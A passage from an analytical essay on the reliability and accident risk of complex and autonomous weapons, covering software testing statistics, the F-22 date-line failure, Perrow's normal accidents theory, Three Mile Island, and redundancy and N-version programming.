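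Evidence could still support more modest levels of reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and thought its basic message still valid, but they denied having proposed a fixed limit for all systems. Fast, cheap computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, and the doubts had shifted to questions such as whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defence laboratory, argued that one can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

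The amount of testing a weapon needs therefore depends on how much harm it could do if it failed. For a gun that can hit only a small area, a failure rate of one in 1,000 engagements might be tolerable, and 3,000 simulated engagements are easy to run. If one failure could kill thousands of people or start a war, the acceptable rate is much lower and may well be impossible to demonstrate.

### The F-22 and the date line

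The statistics also assume that the tests resemble real use. In February 2007 the US Air Force sent F-22 fighters from Hawaii to Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reports that their navigation and communications systems went dead when they crossed the international date line. The pilots could not restart the systems, and tanker aircraft escorted the fighters back to Hawaii.

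Accounts differ on how serious this was. Scharre writes that eight aircraft suffered a total computer failure and that the result was nearly catastrophic. His source is a television interview with a retired general, Don Shepperd, reprinted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*. Shepperd said the navigation system, the fuel systems and part of the communications had failed. The Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), mentions only a software issue that affected navigation, which the general in charge called "a minor issue". FlightGlobal reported that 12 aircraft were involved and asked the Air Force whether the date line was to blame, but the service would confirm only a navigation software problem. According to Time, the manufacturer had a software patch ready within 48 hours.

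If crossing the date line triggered the failure, the cause may have been the change in longitude rather than the change of date, as iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests. Longitude jumps there from nearly 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. A program that stores west as negative and east as positive would register the aircraft's position as changing by almost 360 degrees instantly. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. By April 2007 neither the Air Force nor the manufacturer had publicly explained the cause.

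If the date line did cause the failure, the earlier tests were almost worthless as evidence on this point. Thomas Christie, formerly the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, told Government Executive that the F-22 had been tested extensively at the Edwards and Nellis air bases, which are in California and Nevada. None of the flight hours there involved crossing the date line, so *n* in the rule of three was zero for that condition.

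Christie thought it "almost impossible to thoroughly test everything" in such a complex aircraft. He was surely right, although the date line is common knowledge and a simulated flight to Japan might well have revealed the fault. But the line was only one of a great many ordinary conditions, and the testers had no way to know beforehand which of them would matter. Some of the others were military. According to Government Executive, radar emissions from nearby Navy ships had recently overwhelmed the F-22's sensors over Chesapeake Bay, and nobody had tested the aircraft against the heavy jamming that American forces were using in Iraq.

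### Recognisers that learn from examples

So far the programs have consisted of rules that people wrote. Suppose a munition attacks any radar that transmits within a certain frequency band. Testers can read the rule, try signals just inside and just outside the band, and trace a wrong result to a particular line of code. The rule may be a bad one, if a civilian radar uses the same band, but people can see what it is.

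A weapon that has to recognise tanks in camera images may instead use a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers set these values by training the program on labelled pictures until its answers match the labels, because nobody can write down what a tank looks like from every angle and in all weathers. Without such a definition, it's harder to say what counts as correct behaviour. In effect, the training pictures are the specification, and it doesn't cover anything they leave out. If most of the tanks in the pictures stand on sand, the network may have partly learned to recognise sand.

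Good test results may not reveal this, because if the test pictures come from the same desert, the network will do well on them for the wrong reason. And 3,000 frames from a film of one tank are closer to a single test than to 3,000 independent ones. When testers find an error, the engineers have to train the network again instead of correcting one line of code. Retraining changes values that all of the network's answers depend on, so a repair for lorries may affect buses. Littlewood and Strigini's worry about bad repairs seems to apply more strongly here than to the written programs they had in mind.

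Scharre describes a 2015 experiment that shows how odd the errors can be. Networks that generally identified objects about as well as people also labelled certain patterns of static and wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. He was concerned less by the number of mistakes than by the fact that no human would make them, so an operator could not guess when to expect them.

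The experiment is weak evidence about present weapons, because the researchers searched for patterns that would fool the networks and image recognition has improved enormously since then. It also didn't measure how often the networks misread ordinary scenes. A modern recogniser may well make fewer mistakes than any rule that people could write, and engineers can easily measure its average accuracy by running it on millions of stored images. But that average may not hold for scenes unlike the stored ones, and wars produce many such scenes, partly because the enemy has every reason to hide and disguise its vehicles.

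### Rare failures and many uses

If a weapon fails with probability *p* in each use, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is one in a million, this chance is about 63% after a million uses and about 95% after 3 million.

A "use" in this formula can be any occasion on which the system could make the wrong decision, not just a shot, so there may be a great many uses. Butler and Finelli considered a computer that processes ten inputs a second, as a flight control system might, or 360,000 inputs in ten hours. If an automatic gun did the same, and each input had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of a failure in a single ten-hour watch would be about 30%. To meet the standard of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the chance per input would have to be below about 3 in 1,000 trillion.

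Large fleets have a similar effect. Civil aviation usually requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even this rate allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

The formula assumes that the uses are independent and that *p* stays the same, but identical weapons can easily violate the first assumption. If each of 12 aircraft has a 1% chance of losing its navigation on a given flight, and the failures are independent, there is about an 11% chance that at least one will lose it and practically no chance that all will. If all 12 run the same software and meet the same trigger at the same place, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. The formula would then overstate the risk of at least one failure and badly understate the risk of a mass failure.

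The second assumption is often wrong in a more welcome way, because people learn from failures. The F-22s, for example, flew to Japan about a week later with the problem corrected.

### Objections

Counting faults is a poor way to measure danger. Most failures of a weapon's software would be harmless, such as a display that freezes, and many faults hardly ever cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini mention data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault is little cause for worry, but a program with 10,000 of them would still fail about twice a year. How many of those failures would be dangerous depends on what the software controls, which can't be inferred from the number of lines of code.

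Extra parts can also make a system more reliable. The formula *r*ⁿ applies only where every part is necessary. If a weapon has two sensors that each fail 1% of the time, and either one is enough to prevent a mistake, both will fail together on average once in 10,000 uses, provided that they fail independently.

Complexity may also improve a weapon's judgment. A land mine is about as simple as a weapon can be and is very predictable, but it can't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Scharre accepts that more sophisticated systems can handle a wider range of situations, although their operators find them harder to predict. So a complex weapon might fail in more puzzling ways than a mine and still have fewer unintended victims.

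The safety record of airliners is harder to dismiss than any of these points because it concerns actual deaths. Modern airliners are much more complex than those of the 1960s, and flying has become far safer. Littlewood and Strigini also cite American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year until a large outage in January 1990. Anyone who claims that frequent failures are inevitable in complex machines has to explain cases like these.

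Experience is part of the explanation. Airlines make millions of similar flights every year, investigators publish what they learn from crashes, and a new model usually keeps much of the design of an older one. Along with simple designs, Littlewood and Strigini recommend this sort of small, stepwise change because it makes evidence about the old product relevant to the new one. Weapons mostly lack these advantages. Wars are rarer and less alike than flights, the enemy adapts, and armed forces keep many of their failures secret. They may also have to change a weapon mid-war, as the Army did when it modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict with Iraq.

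Armed forces also have a reason to accept more risk. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Defending against an enemy depends largely on advanced technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against a system's own faults. A government may reasonably give priority to defending against the enemy.

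The airliners refute the claim that complexity always leads to more failures, but they don't refute a narrower one. If engineers build and test two weapons with equal care, and have equal experience with both, the more complex one is likely to contain more undiscovered faults. Greater care or longer experience can make up for the difference. But testing alone can't show that a complex weapon will almost never fail, especially in conditions that nobody thought to test. Before a war, a government may have good grounds to believe that the chance of a dangerous failure is below one in 1,000, but it will rarely have good grounds to believe that it is below one in a billion, even if that is true.

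## Normal accidents, interactive complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow argued that in some systems engineers can't rely on safeguards to catch what testing missed, because failures combine in ways that defeat the safeguards, and each added safeguard makes the system more complex. He called the resulting accidents normal. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopaedia article on the theory, they may be quite rare, but a system of this kind is inevitably vulnerable to them.

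### Two dimensions

Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and by how much slack there is between events.

Interactions are linear if a failure spreads in an order that people expect and can follow. When a machine breaks down in the middle of an assembly line, for example, the stations after it run out of work. Interactions are complex if parts serve several purposes, share connections or feed back into one another, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one step to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later step can disrupt the earlier one.

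A system is tightly coupled if its process can't wait, its steps have only one possible order, only one method works, and it has few spare people or supplies. When something goes wrong, staff can rely only on the buffers that the designers thought to include. In a loosely coupled system, they can improvise. For example, if a university lecturer falls ill, the dean can find another or postpone the course. Kirk's 30-second countdown aboard the Constellation is an extreme case of tight coupling, because he can't delay it and has only one way off the ship.

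The two dimensions give a chart with four cells:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities |

Perrow expected system accidents mainly in the top right cell. A dam can also fail disastrously, but engineers can understand the failure even if they could not have stopped it. Systems can move around the chart. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic control became more loosely coupled once technology made it possible to keep aircraft in narrow, separate lanes.

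### Component failures and system accidents

Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are component failure accidents, in which something breaks and the harm follows in an understandable way. In a system accident, the harm comes from failures interacting in a way people could not have foreseen. The number of deaths does not affect the classification.

An invented example shows why such interactions are hard to foresee. Suppose a plant can suffer 100 kinds of small failure, and each is present on 1% of days, independently of the others. Any particular four of them coincide about once in 274,000 years, so no engineer would plan for those four. But there are nearly 4 million ways to choose four failures out of 100, and at least four will be present on about one day in 54. Most of these coincidences are presumably harmless, and the plant is in danger only if the failures also interact badly.

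Perrow also used the word "accident" more narrowly than most people do. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management theory, he meant an event that damages a system so badly that nobody can use it again. If a shutdown or some other remedy saved the system, he called the event an incident. This definition suits a power plant better than a weapon, because a missile battery can destroy an airliner without being damaged itself.

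### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor's core to steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove a turbine. The following account relies mainly on the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors.

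1. **Automatic shutdown worked.** At about 4 a.m. the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, so these could no longer remove heat from the core. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor. But a core still produces heat after shutdown, because the radioactive products of fission go on decaying.
2. **The backup water supply failed.** Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, as Scharre recounts from Perrow's book. A repair tag for another system covered the light that would have revealed this, and the crew took eight minutes to find out.
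3. **The relief valve worked, then failed.** The pressure around the core rose, and a valve opened to let off steam. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by a local watchdog group, the valve then stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.
4. **The valve's indicator misled the crew.** The control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so nobody knew that cooling water was escaping.
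5. **The water gauge misled them too.** The vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so it had no gauge of its own. The crew relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the same system. That level was high, and they assumed that water covered the core.
6. **Emergency cooling worked until the crew reduced it.** Emergency water was flowing in and threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, which operators were supposed to avoid, so they cut back the flow. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate because the pressure was too low. The water level then dropped and the core overheated.
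7. **The last barrier held.** More than half of the core melted, but the containment around the reactor did not break. *Accidents, Normal* credits somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident, and saw what was wrong, with preventing a complete meltdown.

The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, according to the NRC, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

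Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The plant could easily have coped with any one of them, but nobody had foreseen how they would interact. According to TMIA, the accident would have stayed minor if the relief valve had closed, the crew had closed a backup valve behind it, or the crew had left the emergency pumps on.

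The sources disagree about how much to blame the operators. The NRC includes worker errors among the causes. Perrow, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators". The operators did uncover the core, but their training had taught them to reduce the emergency water when the pressurizer was filling up, and the designers had not considered that pockets of steam could make its level misleading. Scharre describes the valve's indicator light as broken, while *Accidents, Normal* calls the plant's indications "correct, but misleading". An indicator could be both if it showed that the valve had received the signal to close but not whether it had closed, and replacing the crew would not have corrected that design.

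The accident's timing fits the theory less well. Scharre puts everything up to the start of emergency cooling within the first 13 seconds, but after that the crew had more than an hour in which closing the backup valve would probably have saved the core. They lacked an understanding of what was wrong much more than they lacked time. So it seems best to judge coupling by comparing the time available with the time people need to work out what is happening. Two hours can be too short if nobody can tell what the system is doing, even though ten seconds may be plenty when there is a single obvious fault.

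### Central control or local discretion

Tight coupling and complexity make conflicting demands on an organisation. In a tightly coupled system, one operator's actions quickly affect everyone else, so somebody with a view of the whole has to decide and the others have to follow a fixed drill. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are often the only ones who can make sense of a small, odd failure, so they need freedom to depart from the drill. *Book Review*, a review of Perrow's book, observes that arrangements that suit one need are likely to be harmful for the other.

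A line of air-defence batteries would have this problem. If a crew notices that its radar is showing aircraft that aren't there, it should be free to stop firing without asking. But if every crew can stop whenever its screen looks strange, real bombers may get through the gap before headquarters knows about it. *Accidents, Normal* reports that risky systems fairly consistently erred towards central control, and that Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. Advocates of high-reliability theory, who study organisations with unusually good safety records, think shared training and habits can provide both central goals and local freedom.

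Perrow thought that trying harder would reduce failures but wouldn't be enough for every system. He therefore wanted governments to abandon, restrict or tolerate a technology according to how much harm it could do and how costly the alternatives would be. A very hazardous system with a reasonable substitute should be abandoned. If the hazard is smaller or the substitutes are poor, it may be enough to restrict the system or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. In *Normal Accidents*, an essay in The Montreal Review, he repeated his 1984 conclusion that society should abandon existing nuclear plants if it can't break them up into smaller or more independent units.

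Redesign also has drawbacks. *Accidents, Normal* mentions that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. A weapon with more slack would presumably be slower, which an enemy could exploit.

### Weapons on the chart

*Accidents, Normal* lists weapon systems among complex and tightly coupled technologies, but weapons differ too much to all belong in that category.

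A land mine belongs in the same category as the dam. Somebody steps on it and it explodes, which is a simple sequence that leaves no time to intervene. When a mine fails, usually one part has failed. Mines do most of their unintended harm when they work properly and the wrong person steps on them, which a theory of interacting failures doesn't help to explain.

Like a nuclear plant, an air-defence battery is interactively complex and tightly coupled, at least while it is fighting. The radar, clock, software, identification equipment and crew all affect one another, sometimes in hidden ways, as the two methods of converting time did in the Patriot at Dhahran. A crew with a missile approaching may have only seconds to act. The battery at Dhahran was more loosely coupled on a quiet night, when the crew could have restarted the computer with little risk.

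No single point on Perrow's chart can represent a swarm of coordinating drones, because how tightly the swarm is coupled depends on the kind of failure. Its interactions are complex, since each drone reacts to the others as well as to the enemy. The loss of one drone matters little if another can take over its task, and Perrow treated easy substitution as a mark of loose coupling. But the swarm is tightly coupled if one drone wrongly reports a column of lorries as tanks and the others act on the report at once, because the error may reach the whole swarm before a person sees it.

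Perrow's chart includes "military early warning." A nuclear warning network is complex because it connects satellites, radars, computers and command posts, often far apart. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, cites historical work on how links among the American nuclear forces' warning satellites, command posts and patrolling aircraft allowed small technical failures and operator errors to grow into major false alarms. How tightly the network is coupled to launches depends largely on whether the government plans to fire before enemy missiles land or to rely on forces that would survive an attack.

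### Autonomous weapons

UNIDIR and Scharre both applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in 2016, and Maas extended it to artificial intelligence in general. UNIDIR expected at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be part of larger systems that were. It doubted that a well-run organisation could fully make up for this, because even a very careful crew can't correct problems it doesn't see. It also doubted that pairing people with machines would be enough, because automation often changes the human's job instead of removing it, leaving a person to work out what the machine is doing when time is short.

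Commanders may even have good reasons to keep a weapon hard to supervise. UNIDIR gives the example of a surprise attack, where radio silence might matter more than the ability to monitor and stop a weapon. A commander also might not want the weapon to be too predictable, since the enemy could then anticipate what it will do.

Scharre's main concern is the delay before people understand a failure. In 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on the spacecraft Apollo 13. The astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and the controllers on the ground took 17 minutes to trace their strange instrument readings to the tank. An autonomous weapon could attack many targets in that time, and its operators might be too far away to hear or feel a failure. Scharre also treats as normal accidents two incidents in 2003 in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

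Maas argued that many AI systems may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants or aircraft, because they are more opaque and faster. He also noted that opacity makes it harder to learn from near misses. There may be no recognisable sign that a neural network almost labelled a bus as a tank, whereas a pilot knows when he has almost hit a hangar. UNIDIR and Maas both thought that methods for inspecting such networks were at an early stage, so their arguments from opacity, though not those from speed, should weaken as these methods improve.

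Maas allowed two exceptions. A program whose advice passes through a slow human organisation, such as a court, is less likely to have a normal accident, because people have time to notice errors. In fields such as medicine and transport, everyone wants the system to be safe, so even rivals have a reason to share what they learn. He thought neither exception holds on a battlefield. That seems right for air defence, but too sweeping for warfare as a whole. A program that suggests targets for next week's air raids leaves officers plenty of time to check its suggestions, if they choose to.

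Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) say in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous because they can do much more harm, not because they fail in new ways. A machine that kills when it works correctly is more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions. This version of the argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require autonomous weapons to fail unusually often.

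### What an enemy adds

Scharre points out that a weapon, unlike a power plant, operates against people who want it to fail. The enemy hides information, sends false signals and forces faster decisions, which tightens the coupling. If part of a weapon's behaviour is predictable, the enemy can learn to exploit it.

In the invented plant, four failures happened together by chance on one day in 54. But an enemy can deliberately jam the radio, send up decoys and attack at night, all at once, producing a combination of conditions that might otherwise never have occurred while the weapon was in use.

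Accidents can also come from two opposing systems that both work as designed. Neither side can test how its weapons will interact with the other's, because neither will share its software. Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Official investigators concluded that one program had made sales in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and that other firms' fast trading programs had reacted to it. Later research disputed this, and American prosecutors charged a trader with market manipulation that had allegedly contributed to the crash. The analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse, but its causes are too disputed for it to be a clear example of an accidental interaction between programs.

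Regulators responded with automatic trading halts for shares that fall too fast, and on one day in August 2015 the exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times. A halt loosens the coupling by giving people time to think. It works because the exchanges can impose it on everyone, but in a war nobody has that power over both sides.

Rivalry also makes Perrow's advice harder to follow. A country can replace nuclear power with gas whatever its neighbours do, but what it loses by giving up a fast autonomous weapon depends on whether the enemy gives up its own. Maas adds that governments competing for a lead in AI may deploy relatively untested systems, even if they want to be careful.

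### Testing the theory

Scharre writes that in complex, tightly coupled systems accidents are "inevitable over a long enough time horizon". If they happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − e^(−λ*T*).

Given enough time, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty for any accident rate above zero. Accidents are therefore inevitable in this sense both for a weapon that averages one every 100 years and for a weapon that averages one every 100,000 years. But over 30 years in service, the chance of an accident is about 26% for the first weapon and 0.03% for the second. Williams and Yampolskiy report an objection from Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", because the accident may not be due until long after the system has been retired.

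An accident isn't inevitable if the rate falls fast enough. Suppose a system starts out averaging one accident per century, and engineers learn enough to halve that rate every ten years. The chance that it ever has an accident is about 13%, however long it runs.

The theory doesn't give the rate. In the plant with 100 kinds of small failure, the rate depends on how many of the 4 million sets of four are dangerous. A dangerous set will occur about once in 700 years if one set in 10,000 is dangerous, but about once in 70,000 years if one in a million is. Nobody can inspect 4 million combinations to find out which figure is closer, and Scharre concedes that people often can't predict the rate accurately.

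Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure. Perrow listed the signs of each, such as feedback loops or a lack of spare equipment, but an analyst can't tell from a list how to weigh ten feedback loops against one missing spare pump. Even people who use the theory sometimes confuse the two dimensions. UNIDIR says that machine learning systems tend to be tightly coupled because many of them consist of a single, largely opaque network, but opacity is a sign of complexity. A very opaque network would still be loosely coupled if an analyst had a week to check its answers.

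Another difficulty is that few famous disasters meet Perrow's strict definition. His Montreal Review essay defines a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" but several failures still interact unexpectedly. He excluded the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Accidents, Normal* also excludes the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India, because people made large mistakes and the accidents were clearly avoidable.

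This removes much of the evidence that other writers rely on. UNIDIR cites Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles to support the claim that accidents are inevitable. Scharre uses Challenger and Fukushima. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, then waves more than 40 feet high came over its 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. That was a common-cause failure, and higher walls would have prevented it. In 1984, Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. His prediction came true at Chernobyl two years later, but he didn't regard Chernobyl as a normal accident, so it hardly confirms his explanation of why such disasters happen.

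Even Three Mile Island is an imperfect example. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the people who ran the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow claimed that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. That may be true, but it can't be shown from this accident.

A friendly-fire case from the early 1990s seems to fit somewhat better. Two American fighters shot down two friendly helicopters in clear weather. The helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had called them by radio and flown past to look at them. *Accidents, Normal* describes a study by Scott Snook (2000), who traced the shooting to many small mistakes and mismatches between organisations. Afterwards the authorities took hundreds of remedial steps, most of them largely irrelevant to what had gone wrong. The pilots themselves decided to fire, so an accident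 of this type doesn't require an autonomous weapon.

Perrow later became more optimistic about catastrophes than his theory might suggest. Hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a disaster like Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but it has happened only once. For a catastrophe, a large leak must coincide with the wrong wind, many people nearby and no warning. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that had the same potential but lacked some of these conditions.

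This is evidence that most accidents stay small, though 17 cases are not many. If the releases are independent and equally dangerous, seeing no catastrophes in 17 gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in six such releases would become catastrophic. Weapons also lack some of this protection. A leaking plant has to be upwind of a town to kill many people, but armed forces design weapons to reach people and often use them where people are.

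The theory would be easier to test as a comparison. Among systems that are equally hazardous and operated with equal care, the complex and tightly coupled ones should have more system accidents per hour of use. Researchers would have to rate each system on these traits before looking at its accident record. Otherwise they might call a system complex because it had a puzzling accident, or leave out a crash because they decided afterwards that somebody must have been careless. They would also need records of operating hours and near misses, which airlines collect routinely but armed forces often keep secret.

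## Technical safeguards and how they fail

Perrow thought of safeguards mostly as extra parts that make a system more complex. But some add far more complexity than others. A steel pin that blocks a trigger affects almost nothing else, whereas a second computer that checks the first needs power, data and a rule for settling disagreements. Technical safeguards also do different jobs, and each job has its own ways of going wrong:

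| Job | Examples | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent activation | Safety pin, coded lock, fuze that arms only after the spin of a fired shell | A short circuit imitates the order to arm |
| Prevent an attack on the wrong target | Transponder that identifies friendly aircraft, map of areas where the weapon may not fire | The transponder breaks, or the map is out of date |
| Stop a weapon that has gone wrong | Radio command to break off, switch that cuts the power | Jamming blocks the command |
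| Make the weapon harmless afterwards | Self-destruct fuze, battery that runs down | The impact damages the fuze |

A reliable timer would have stopped the planet killer long before it reached another galaxy, but it wouldn't have saved the first planets in the machine's path.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017) explains that any munition the US armed services might use in joint operations needs a joint safety review, which covers storage, handling, transport and use throughout the weapon's life. For most of that life the weapon should do nothing, so what a safeguard has to prevent is fairly clear. Safeguarding the weapon is harder once it is supposed to attack some things and not others.

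### Redundancy and shared flaws

Engineers who don't fully trust one safeguard usually add more. If three independent checks each miss 1% of errors, the chance that all three miss the same error is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million.

Now suppose that the checks also share a flaw, such as a common power supply, which defeats all of them 0.1% of the time. The chance that an error gets through becomes

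0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001), or about one in 1,000.

The shared flaw makes the system about 1,000 times more likely to fail, and adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth check would cut the chance of four separate misses to one in 100 million, but the total chance of failure would still be about one in 1,000. Halving the risk from the shared flaw would halve that total.

The flooded generators at Fukushima show how misleading it can be to assume that backups fail independently. If each of the 13 generators had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, at least 12 would fail together on about one day in 10²³. The tsunami disabled 12 in one afternoon. The remaining generator, which was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building, kept two of the six reactors safe. Its different design and position protected the plant more than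 several extra generators in the flooded basements would have.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives a similar example from aviation. The DC-10 airliner had three sets of hydraulic lines, but all three ran through one part of the fuselage, and an accident destroyed that part. Norman also mentions a pilot whose instruments indicated that all three engines were failing. The pilot assumed that the engines would fail independently, which made the chance of this one in a million, so he rejected a correct warning.

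Redundant checks can also stop a weapon from firing in an emergency. Suppose three independent checks each miss 1% of wrong targets and wrongly block 1% of right ones. If any single check can block a shot, the weapon attacks only one wrong target in a million, but it refuses about 3% of the right ones. If it takes two of the three checks to block a shot, both error rates are about 0.03%. A captain whose ship is under attack may well prefer the two-out-of-three rule, even though it lets through about 300 times as many wrong targets.

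### Independently written programs

Identical copies of a program don't protect against a mistake in the program. A second Patriot battery at Dhahran with the same software and the same running time would have had the same clock error. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that spare hardware works well against physical wear, because parts tend to wear out independently, but that the benefit doesn't automatically carry over to design faults.

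One remedy is to have several teams write the program separately from the same specification, then run all the versions and take the majority output. This method, called N-version programming, assumes that the teams make mistakes independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

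Knight and Leveson chose a problem relevant to weapons accidents. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions without discussing the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

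Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The published counts can also be used to calculate how much protection extra programs gave. The table shows averages over all possible pairs and sets of three programs.

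| Programs that must all fail | Failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 702 | 702 |
| Two | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three | 1.1 | 0.00016 |

Adding a second program cut failures by a factor of about 50, but the factor would have been nearly 2,000 if the programs had failed independently. With three programs, assuming independence underestimates failures by a factor of about 7,000. The assumption therefore matters more as engineers rely more on redundancy.

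These figures probably overstate the danger. In the experiment, a program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the decision to launch. Two programs that fail the same test may also give different wrong answers, and comparing their answers would reveal the disagreement.

The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not always on a computer with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people make mistakes in the same places because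 some parts of a problem are harder. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they didn't conclude that the method was useless. Some of the method's advocates attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described their work inaccurately.

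It is also hard to show that a particular set of programs is an exception, because ruling out a very rare joint failure takes as many trials as ruling out any other equally rare failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability levels where engineers most want to assume it.

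The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions cheap. Cost used to be the main obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. But programmers at two universities made the same mistakes, so several programs from one language model may well share even more mistakes.

Disagreement between programs is most useful when there is a safe way to respond to it. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. Stopping the trains is inconvenient but safe. The nearest equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire, which is safe if the target is a bus but may be fatal if it is an incoming missile.

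### Safeguards that cause accidents

A safeguard can itself cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) cites the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which came close to a meltdown in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

The political scientist Scott Sagan developed this idea in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways added protection can backfire.

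**An added part can bring down the whole system.** Sagan's illustration, as Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, retells it, is an aircraft with several engines. More engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but they make it more likely that at least one will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft can fly on one engine, and that on each flight an engine has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping and a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire. With *n* engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about

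(1/1,000)ⁿ + *n*/100,000.

The risk is about one in 990 with one engine, one in 48,000 with two and one in 33,000 with three. Adding a second engine therefore greatly reduces the risk, but adding a third increases it again. A guard who secretly works for the attackers is a guard force's equivalent of the fire.

People may check less carefully when they rely on others to catch mistakes, which Sagan called social shirking. Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem, since each could assume that somebody else had looked carefully.

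**People take more risks.** If a machine has a backup limit, its operators may be willing to go past the main one. An artillery commander who believes unexploded shells will destroy themselves may be more willing to fire near a village.

Norman also warns that if a safeguard gets in the way of work, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for instance by propping a locked door open with a waste basket.

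How much these effects matter depends on their size, which Sagan didn't measure. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how sensitive the argument is. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each further guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of everyone. Bunn kept the starting point but let each further guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The total effectiveness of the force then comes out as follows:

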